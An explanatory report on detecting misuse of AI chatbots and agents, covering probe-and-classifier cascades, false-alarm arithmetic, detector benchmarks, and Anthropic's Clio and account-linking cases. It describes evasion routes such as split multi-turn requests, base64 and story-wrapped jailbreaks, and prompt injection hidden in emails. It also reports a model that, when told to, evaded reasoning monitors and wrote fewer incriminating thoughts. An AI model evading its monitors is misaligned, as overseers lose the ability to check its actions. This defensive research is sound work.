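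The selected probe missed about 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation and 42% of prompts that another AI model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same prompts, missed about 14% and 21%, respectively. The researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

Harmless questions about security also caused far more false alarms than ordinary programming requests. The probe flagged 6.7% of the security questions and 0.7% of the programming requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% and 0.3%. This was partly deliberate. When choosing thresholds, Google treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google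 now uses on the public version of Gemini.

### Screening everything cheaply, then looking closer

Language models are usually better judges than probes but use more computing power, so developers combine them. In a cascade, a lightweight detector screens all traffic, and a more compute-intensive classifier examines only what the detector flags. Developers set the detector's threshold low, accepting many false alarms, because misuse that the detector misses never reaches the classifier. A false alarm only uses some extra computing power, and the user never notices it.

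The savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the cheap detector costs c per exchange, the expensive one costs C, and the cheap one passes on a share s of the traffic, then the average cost per exchange is:

c + s × C

Anthropic first built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. The smaller one read all the traffic, using about a third as much compute as the larger one would have, and passed on roughly 10% to the larger one. The cascade therefore used about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the smaller classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of that. Anthropic then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. This cut the total to about 5.5% of the larger classifier's compute, roughly an eighth of what the earlier cascade needed.

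Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs. The older design is a rebuild of the 2025 system, with separate classifiers for prompts and outputs.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
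| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. The newest design would add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older design still adds about 25%, as it did in 2025. This makes it practical for a company to check every conversation, when before it might have had to choose which users or models to protect.

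The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But in their own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two exchange-classifier designs without a probe refused less than the newest one. The rates also count correct refusals, so it is hard to tell from a rate of one in 2,000 how many of the blocked users were innocent.

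The security figure is based on a single serious weakness, which the attackers found in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. None of them found a method that worked on all eight questions. No paid attacker found such a method against the cascade of two exchange classifiers either, but experts outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The failure of paid attackers to find such a method therefore does not show that a determined specialist would also fail.

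Google's cascade can flag a prompt on its probe's score alone, whereas Anthropic's never refuses an exchange on that basis. In Anthropic's system, if the probe's score is high enough, the exchange classifier reads the exchange too, and the system blends the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. Kramár and colleagues instead gave Google's probe two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only those with inconclusive scores in between to Gemini for a decision. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of the prompts, this arrangement made fewer errors, weighted by seriousness, than either the probe or Gemini alone. Another setting did better than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the savings are too large to be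 due to chance.

Adding a crude detector to a good one can improve the results. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe and the classifier tending to make different mistakes, so that averaging their scores cancels out some of the errors. They found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

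According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier in OpenAI's cascade for biology determines only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, then looks for danger. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges from the start. Sorting by topic is easier, but it sends many harmless biology conversations to the second classifier.

### Classifiers in use in 2026

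Developers describe each new model's safeguards in a system card, a report released with the model. According to recent cards, how strict the classifiers are depends largely on the topic and the model's abilities, and a flag can lead to several actions short of a ban.

Some of the strictest safeguards are those against chemical and biological weapons. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic judges that the model could help with known types of these weapons but not with new ones. It therefore applies the same "ASL-3" protections it used for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make such weapons.

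Anthropic bases a model's safeguards against cyberattacks on how good the model is at hacking. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model in this area, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying that because Opus 5 comes closer to Mythos 5, its default safeguards will resemble those on Fable 5, a more heavily protected model.

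NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes the system on Opus 5 as a cascade like the one in Anthropic's research. A probe checks all traffic and sends what it flags to a language model classifier. Users may search for vulnerabilities in source code because this is a normal part of making it secure. The system blocks the same search in compiled programs, the finished versions that companies distribute, because attackers are more likely to need it. Security professionals can apply to have some blocks lifted. The classifier can detect which kind of code a user is searching but not the user's intentions, and defenders also have good reasons to examine compiled programs.

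OpenAI sets a similar limit for Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users can have the model review code for security but cannot have it create exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. OpenAI plans to give vetted users more of these abilities. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so it can answer a prompt from one account and refuse the same prompt from another.

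A flag can also switch the user to a different model. Anthropic's Fable 5 has a safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models, and when it triggers, an Opus model takes over. If the safeguard triggers by mistake, this disrupts the user less than a refusal would, since they still have a capable model to work with.

OpenAI's checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself run whenever the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and can stop it mid-task. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may then be able to review the action and let the task continue. Over the API, the task stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this monitoring takes significant computing power. It also reports a weakness in monitoring that relies on reading a model's reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade such monitors, it sometimes succeeded,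 and it was less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts.

The card's jailbreak tests cover the model without its classifiers. OpenAI says the tests therefore measure only one layer of protection. It also says the classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain, but these tests cannot measure how much harder.

Most of the detectors described here judge a single prompt or conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) that a harmful goal can be split into requests that each look innocent. OpenAI has begun to address this for its high-risk users by giving its monitoring systems more context than a single conversation provides.

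## Why rare misuse produces many false alarms

Most conversations a misuse detector flags are harmless, even when the detector makes few mistakes, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. The share of flagged conversations that are harmless depends on the detector's recall, its false positive rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful.

Suppose a service handles N conversations with base rate b. Then bN of them are harmful, and a detector with recall r flags rbN of those. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and a detector with false positive rate f flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

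precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 95 of the harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. At five minutes per case, reviewing the flags would take about 840 hours every day.

Better recall would barely improve precision here. Raising recall from 95% to 100% adds five correct flags to 10,000 wrong ones, whereas halving the false positive rate nearly doubles precision. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

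The base rate matters just as much, and it varies by subject. If harmful conversations were as common as hateful threats in OpenAI's sampled prompts (0.017%), about 14% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be right. If the developer ran it only on accounts with earlier violations, and one in 1,000 of their conversations was harmful, nearly half the flags would be right.

### Adding a second stage

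A cascade can greatly reduce the amount of review. Suppose the second detector keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. About 86 harmful and 200 harmless conversations remain, precision rises to about 30%, and the daily review work falls to 24 hours. However, the system now misses about 14 out of 100 harmful conversations instead of five.

The 2% is the share of the first detector's false alarms that the second detector also flags. That share is likely to be higher than the second detector's false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because both may well flag the same harmless messages, such as a toxicologist's question, especially if they learned from the same examples. If the second detector kept 20% of the false alarms, 2,000 would remain, precision would be about 4%, and review would take about 174 hours a day.

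A second detector that resembles the first will also flag most of the harmful conversations the first one caught, so it discards few correct flags. A less similar detector removes more false alarms but may also discard some real cases.

### Where to set the threshold

These invented figures show how the first detector might perform at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful conversations flagged (of 100) | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision | Hours of review a day |
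|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 89 |
| Medium | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 |
| Low | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 8,342 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 25 more harmful conversations and takes about 30 hours of review for each one found. Lowering it from medium to low finds only four more and takes about 1,900 hours for each.

Whether reviewing many false alarms is worth it depends on how much harm a missed case does. If a review costs c dollars and catching a harmful conversation prevents an average of L dollars in harm, a review pays off when the probability that the conversation is harmful is above c/L. For example, if a review costs $5 and catching a fraudster prevents $1,000 of losses, the developer should review conversations with more than a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent.

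For a biological weapon, L is much larger. Even if only one dangerous conversation in 10,000 would lead to an attack, and the attack would cost $10 billion, catching a dangerous conversation is worth $1 million on average. The developer should then review anything with more than a one in 200,000 chance of being dangerous. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, this rule would justify reading every conversation on the service, which would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. The calculation also leaves out the loss of privacy. So a developer has good reason to set a much lower threshold for weapons than for fraud, but the number of reviewers and the intrusion on innocent users limit how low it can go.

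Fraud is also more common than seeking help with a weapon, and a fraudster who contacts many victims gives the developer several chances to notice. Someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one good answer. The developer therefore has to set the threshold for flagging lowest where misuse is rarest, and false alarms outnumber real cases the most there.

### Scores that mislead

Researchers often test detectors on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and report accuracy, the share of examples the detector judges correctly. Accuracy is nearly useless on real traffic. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time, compared with only 99.9% for the detector that catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations.

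Another common measure, the F1 score, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It ignores the harmless examples that a detector correctly leaves alone, so doing nothing no longer looks good. But it depends on precision, which depends on the base rate. A balanced test can therefore favour the wrong detector, as these two invented ones show:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
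|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| F1 on a balanced test | 0.974 | 0.985 |
| F1 when 1 in 100,000 is harmful | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Harmless conversations flagged a day | 10,000 | 200,000 |

B scores higher on the balanced test, but on the chatbot it would flag four more harmful conversations a day and 190,000 more harmless ones.

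To avoid this, researchers can fix the false positive rate and compare detectors by recall, the share of misuse each one catches at that rate. Neither number changes with the base rate, because each is calculated from only the harmful or only the harmless examples. A developer can set the false positive rate according to how many cases its staff can review. If they have time for 1,000 false alarms a day, the chatbot's developer can accept a false positive rate of 0.01% and should choose the detector with the highest recall at that rate.

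Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for this reason and report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. That limit is far too loose for a large chatbot, where it could mean a million false alarms a day. But a small test cannot establish a much lower rate. If a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless examples, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Pramod and colleagues' main test of harmful tasks split into smaller requests has 583 harmless transcripts, so even a perfect result would only show that the rate was below about 0.5%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless examples with no mistakes.

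The measured false alarm rate also depends on which harmless examples are in the test. Google's probe for cyberattacks flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary programming requests, so a test made up mostly of security questions would give a much higher false alarm rate than one made up mostly of programming requests.

None of these measures shows whether a flag comes in time. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely if it comes after an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools) first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the attack. In their example, an agent drafts a phishing email, commits to sending it at message 25 of the transcript, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would be too late to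 stop the theft.

### Independent tests of detectors

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, tested detectors that other companies can add to their chatbots, and reported the results in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. It ran most of the tests in January and February 2025. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts on 11 subjects, including fraud, hacking and weapons, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. Over 5,000 further prompts are jailbreaks that disguise these requests. Some use a simple encoding such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, while others wrap the request in a story or use PAIR, an automated method for generating attacks.

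CeSIA tested specialised products including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, Meta's Prompt Guard and Nvidia's NeMo. It also gave general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, and they did better than all the specialised products.

Many of the products seemed to respond to the style of a jailbreak rather than the content of the request. Some missed a plain question about how to build a bomb, yet flagged anything in a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. LLM Guard did well against PAIR jailbreaks but caught no harmful prompts written in base64. NeMo, the best of the specialised products, works by giving instructions to a general model. No system caught more than 80% of the harmful prompts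 in every category.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to products designed to detect jailbreaks, since a plain question about bombs is not a jailbreak. CeSIA replies that a filter against misuse has to handle both. This is a good reason not to rely on such a product alone, but it does not show that the product fails to detect jailbreaks.

Half of the BELLS score depends on how rarely a detector flags harmless direct prompts, a quarter on how often it catches direct harmful requests, and a quarter on how often it catches disguised ones. But the test has only 330 harmless direct prompts, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 0.9%, which would mean 90,000 false alarms a day on the invented chatbot. BELLS therefore gives good evidence about which detectors respond to a prompt's meaning, but much weaker evidence about which could screen all the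 traffic on a large service.

CeSIA also found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful, or refuse ones that they classify as harmless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 did so on over 50%. Asking a model separately whether a request is harmful can therefore catch requests that the same model would have answered. One reader objected that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the compute required, but cascades like Anthropic's have since removed most of the extra compute.

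Later results support CeSIA's view that a detector needs a broad understanding of language, but they don't support the idea that a general model with a short instruction is always the best choice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, whose weights anyone can download, judge text against a written policy that the user supplies. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, these models beat GPT-5 on tests involving several policies, but OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex classification tasks. Google's comparison of its probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had no clear winner. These results come from the companies that built the detectors. CeSIA considered Anthropic's constitutional classifiers promising but could not test them because they were not publicly available.

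A detector's instructions can also greatly affect how well it works. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, a third party had hidden a malicious instruction in material the agent read, such as an email. On these attacks, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. The score is the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

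### OpenAI's claim of 48% fewer flags

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for child sexual abuse images (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). The company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The estimate came from an early internal evaluation, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. If it is right, reviewers will have to look at about half as many images, which matters a great deal when the images are this distressing.

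OpenAI also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first two figures, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags gives 1/0.52, or about 1.9 times the precision. The precision itself can't be calculated from these figures, as it could have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%. "Roughly the same number" could also include a small loss of true cases, and a comparison with the old tool cannot count abusive images that both tools miss.

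Newsroom America reports more specific results from two companies that tried the classifier early. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures don't show that the classifier worked better at fal, because the companies may have different base rates and thresholds, and a ban is a different test from a reviewer's confirmation. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model card, a document describing the classifier and its limits, explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. ROOST, a non-profit that builds open-source safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the launch.

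Such documents are rare for child safety tools. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) write in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that organisations routinely give up on these tools because they cannot evaluate how well the tools work.

### Counting what the detector missed

Reviewing flagged conversations does not reveal how many harmful ones the detector missed. OpenAI says its experts review possible child abuse only when a classifier flags it, so an abusive image that the classifier misses does not reach them through this process. ROOST points out that figures from child protection hotlines also depend on how much companies detect and report, so they can rise even if the amount of abuse does not.

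One solution is to test the detector on examples already known to be harmful. This can also reveal misses that are hidden in an overall figure. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that OpenAI's new classifier caught about 61% of abusive test images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They warn that abuse of Black children may be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble real ones. But tests on known examples can't show how well the detector catches kinds of misuse that nobody has found yet.

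To find misuse that flagging missed, the developer can read a random sample of unflagged conversations. This works well when harm is common. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* used a sample to estimate that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

When misuse is rare, a random sample will usually contain none. The invented chatbot's first detector misses five harmful conversations a day among almost 10 million unflagged ones. A reviewer would have to read about 2 million conversations to find one of the five, which would take over 160,000 hours. Suppose the developer instead spends about 830 hours reading 10,000 at random and finds nothing. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.03% of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, or about 3,000 a day. The audit could rule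 out a disastrous failure but could not distinguish five missed cases from 500.

The developer can get more from the same effort by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. In the threshold table, lowering the threshold from medium to low adds four harmful conversations and 90,000 harmless ones. In that group, a reviewer would find a harmful conversation about once in every 22,500. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer divides the unflagged traffic into groups by score, samples each group separately, and adds up the results:

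estimated misses = sum over groups of (misses found × conversations in the group / conversations read)

The low-scoring groups must stay in the sample, even though they contain almost no harmful conversations. Skipping them would leave out the fifth missed conversation in the example, which scores below even the low threshold. But if the developer reads only one in 1,000 of those conversations, each harmful one it finds adds 1,000 to the estimate, so a single find can change the result enormously. The audit would be cheaper if a stronger model read a larger sample first and people read only what it flagged, but it would still not count requests disguised well enough to get past both the detector and the model.

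## Finding misuse spread over many messages and accounts

Some misuse contains no single message that a classifier could reasonably flag. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The request can look identical in both cases, and the fraud is only apparent from the many other clicks around it.

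A developer can count how many of a user's messages its classifiers flag and investigate users with high counts. But this method misses the click farm if the classifiers flag none of its clicks. To detect it, a monitor has to examine several messages together, which may include the conversation so far, the user's other conversations, or messages from other accounts that behave the same way.

### Adding up weak evidence

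A message that proves nothing can still make misuse a little more likely. If a certain kind of message is three times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones, seeing one triples the odds that the conversation is harmful. With several such messages, the odds multiply:

odds after = odds before × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

Each m is how many times more common that message is in harmful conversations than in harmless ones. On the invented chatbot from the previous section, one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. After one message with m = 3, the chance of harm is only about 3 in 100,000. After ten such messages, it is about 37%, which easily justifies a review.

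This calculation assumes that each message is independent evidence, which is rarely true. A student taking a network security course might ask ten questions that resemble an attacker's, all because of the course. A monitor that multiplied the odds once for each question would flag much of the class.

Monitors built on language models usually skip the multiplication and estimate suspicion directly. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues prompted for their Oxford benchmark score a conversation from 1 to 10 at each check and flag it when the score first reaches a threshold. Some read only the newest message, while others reread the whole conversation, which takes more computation as the conversation grows. If all messages are the same length, rereading everything after each of n messages means reading n(n + 1)/2 messages in total, or 2,485 for a conversation of 70. In practice the computation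 grows less steeply, partly because a monitor does not have to check after every message.

A longer history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were simply given more of the history missed it, and the only one that caught it kept track of suspicious signs as they accumulated. Another study they cite found that monitors often do better when they see less. One design in the Oxford benchmark therefore has a model first pick out relevant quotations from the conversation and then score only those.

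### Flagging at the right moment

The benchmark's main set for split requests contains 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. In each harmful transcript, a user leads an AI agent to a harmful goal through three to thirteen requests, none of which would achieve the goal alone.

Pramod and colleagues call the period in which a flag counts as timely the "harm window". It runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the attack. Ordinary recall counts a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript, so it has three parts:

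recall = share flagged early + share flagged in the window + share flagged late

Their stricter measure counts only the middle part. The table shows how four of the monitors, all run on Google's Gemma 4 model, performed on split requests. As in the previous section, guessing gets a separation score of 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. For the last two columns, monitors could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

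| What the monitor reads and judges | Separation score | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest agent message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation; the intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitors that read the conversation up to the current message found many more of the harmful transcripts, but even the best of them placed its first flag in the window only half the time. The monitor with no memory did surprisingly well, which suggests that many of the split tasks include a step that looks wrong by itself.

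Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had happened. Also accepting flags up to four messages before the window raised the share of timely flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared.

How much this matters depends on what a flag does. An early flag that stops the agent prevents the attack, but it could also stop honest users who take the same steps. If the flag sends the conversation to a reviewer, the reviewer may open it before there is anything to find and dismiss the case. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping an early flag open and checking the conversation again later.

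The benchmark also includes transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful request. When the agent refused at the point where the window would have opened, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did no harm. But some of them would be useful leads for a developer looking for people who misuse its model. OpenAI's discovery of the Chinese influence operation involved a user whose request ChatGPT had refused.

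The benchmark's simulated transcripts may share patterns that real conversations lack, because Gemma 4 wrote all of the agent's new messages and invented the results of its tools. An AI rater decided where the harm began in the split requests. When a different model relabelled 40 transcripts, the two chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time, so some "early" flags may depend on a debatable label. The timing figures also somewhat overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold using the same transcripts they scored it on. With thresholds chosen on separate transcripts, Gemma's share of timely flags on split requests fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

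Above all, these results do not show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them. Each transcript also contains the whole task in one conversation, whereas a real user can stop and continue a week later from another account. Developers have to analyse stored records to find misuse spread out in this way.

### Grouping similar conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns across very large numbers of conversations. Clio needs no list of forbidden subjects, so it can reveal misuse that nobody expected. It works in five steps:

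1. **Summarise.** A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio also records simple facts, such as the number of turns.
2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Clio then groups nearby embeddings.
3. **Label.** A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description.
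4. **Arrange.** Clio sorts what may be thousands of groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down.
5. **Inspect.** Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or safety classifier scores.

For the clustering, Clio uses a standard method called k-means. It starts with k points as the centres of the groups, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. This reduces the total squared distance between the conversations and their centres:

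total = sum over conversations of ‖x − c‖²

Here x is a conversation's embedding and c is the centre of its group. Because the embeddings represent meaning, two requests can be in the same group even if they share few words.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, it removes small groups and hides identities. For safety work it keeps the small groups, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. In one group, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. Clio also revealed a set of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their text enough to evade a search for matching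 words.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but the test did not measure what share of abusive networks it finds. Clio is also cheap to run. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so covering all 10 million daily conversations on the invented chatbot would cost about $4,900 a day at the same rate.

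Clio can also help find a classifier's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared the average rating in each group with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). The groups where they disagreed showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes. But the comparison treats Claude's rating as correct, so it cannot reveal harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

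Clio is much less useful for rare misuse. If one conversation in a million includes a request for help with a weapon, k-means will put it in the nearest large group, and the group's label will describe the other conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. They also say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone, since a suspicious group may include innocent users.

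### Summarising what one user does

Hierarchical summarisation examines a single user's activity in more depth. Anthropic developed it for Claude's computer use feature, released in October 2024, which lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. One interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, too much for a reviewer to read across hundreds of interactions.

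A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. The system then collects hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and a model writes a report that describes the different kinds of use, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The click farm should become visible at this stage, because the summaries together show that the user did little except click.

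The model also assigns the activity a harm level, following written guidance with examples, and the system uses that level to choose which reports people should read. The guidance includes an instruction to flag obvious harm even if no example covers it. Sumers and colleagues report that the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the guidance did not mention.

If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The sample matters because a model that has misunderstood the user could cite the few interactions that fit its mistake. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user, and can also switch off computer use for accounts that show signs of misuse.

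Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. If the accuracy rate held for a user with 300 interactions, about 12 summaries would be too inaccurate. These errors would hardly affect the conclusion about a click farm, where most interactions are alike, but they could matter if the only evidence of misuse were in one of those 12 interactions.

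The reports on whole users are harder to check. Sumers and colleagues say these reports proved highly reliable in practice and that Anthropic measured their precision and recall against reviewers' decisions, but give no figures. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour they found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse of an early, limited feature, or the system may have missed it.

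### Linking accounts

An operation that uses many accounts can leave each one with a short and fairly innocent history. To connect them, a developer can compare payment details, since two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same owner. The developer can also check whether accounts use the same internet address, or send prompts with the same unusual layout at the same hours.

All these signals can mislead. Colleagues may share a company card, and thousands of students may share a university's internet connection. A VPN, a service that replaces a user's internet address with its own, makes strangers appear to be in the same place. A match is stronger evidence when unrelated accounts rarely share the feature, so an odd phrase repeated in hundreds of prompts can be better evidence than an internet address that many people use. Several weak matches can together be strong evidence,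 but only if they don't all have the same innocent cause.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Every batch his software requested had 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, and Anthropic has since built detectors for the operation's habits in case he returns. The report also describes three Iranian propaganda operations whose members hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and who employed them. The accounts in another operation, run on behalf of an exiled Iranian opposition group, shared no infrastructure, but Anthropic found the same working methods in all of them.

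Misusers can also hide behind stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify customers. Whoever uses a stolen key appears to be the customer it belongs to. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with their owners' traffic. An account's history then mixes the thief's activity with the victim's, and its payment details identify the victim. A developer may have to notice that some of the traffic no longer resembles the customer's usual work.

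Companies can help each other find operations that move between services. Anthropic began investigating a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI reported that a previous offender had returned to OpenAI's service. Anthropic then found an account that used Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. It removed the account and the organisation behind it. In another case, a tip from outside researchers, INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Both outside reports came before any alert from Anthropic's own monitoring.

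### How long detection took in real cases

The best-known case is an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers claimed to be employees of security firms testing defences, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

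Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say which measurement revealed it. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, faster than anyone could type them. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers worked unnoticed. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, which its response came too late to prevent.

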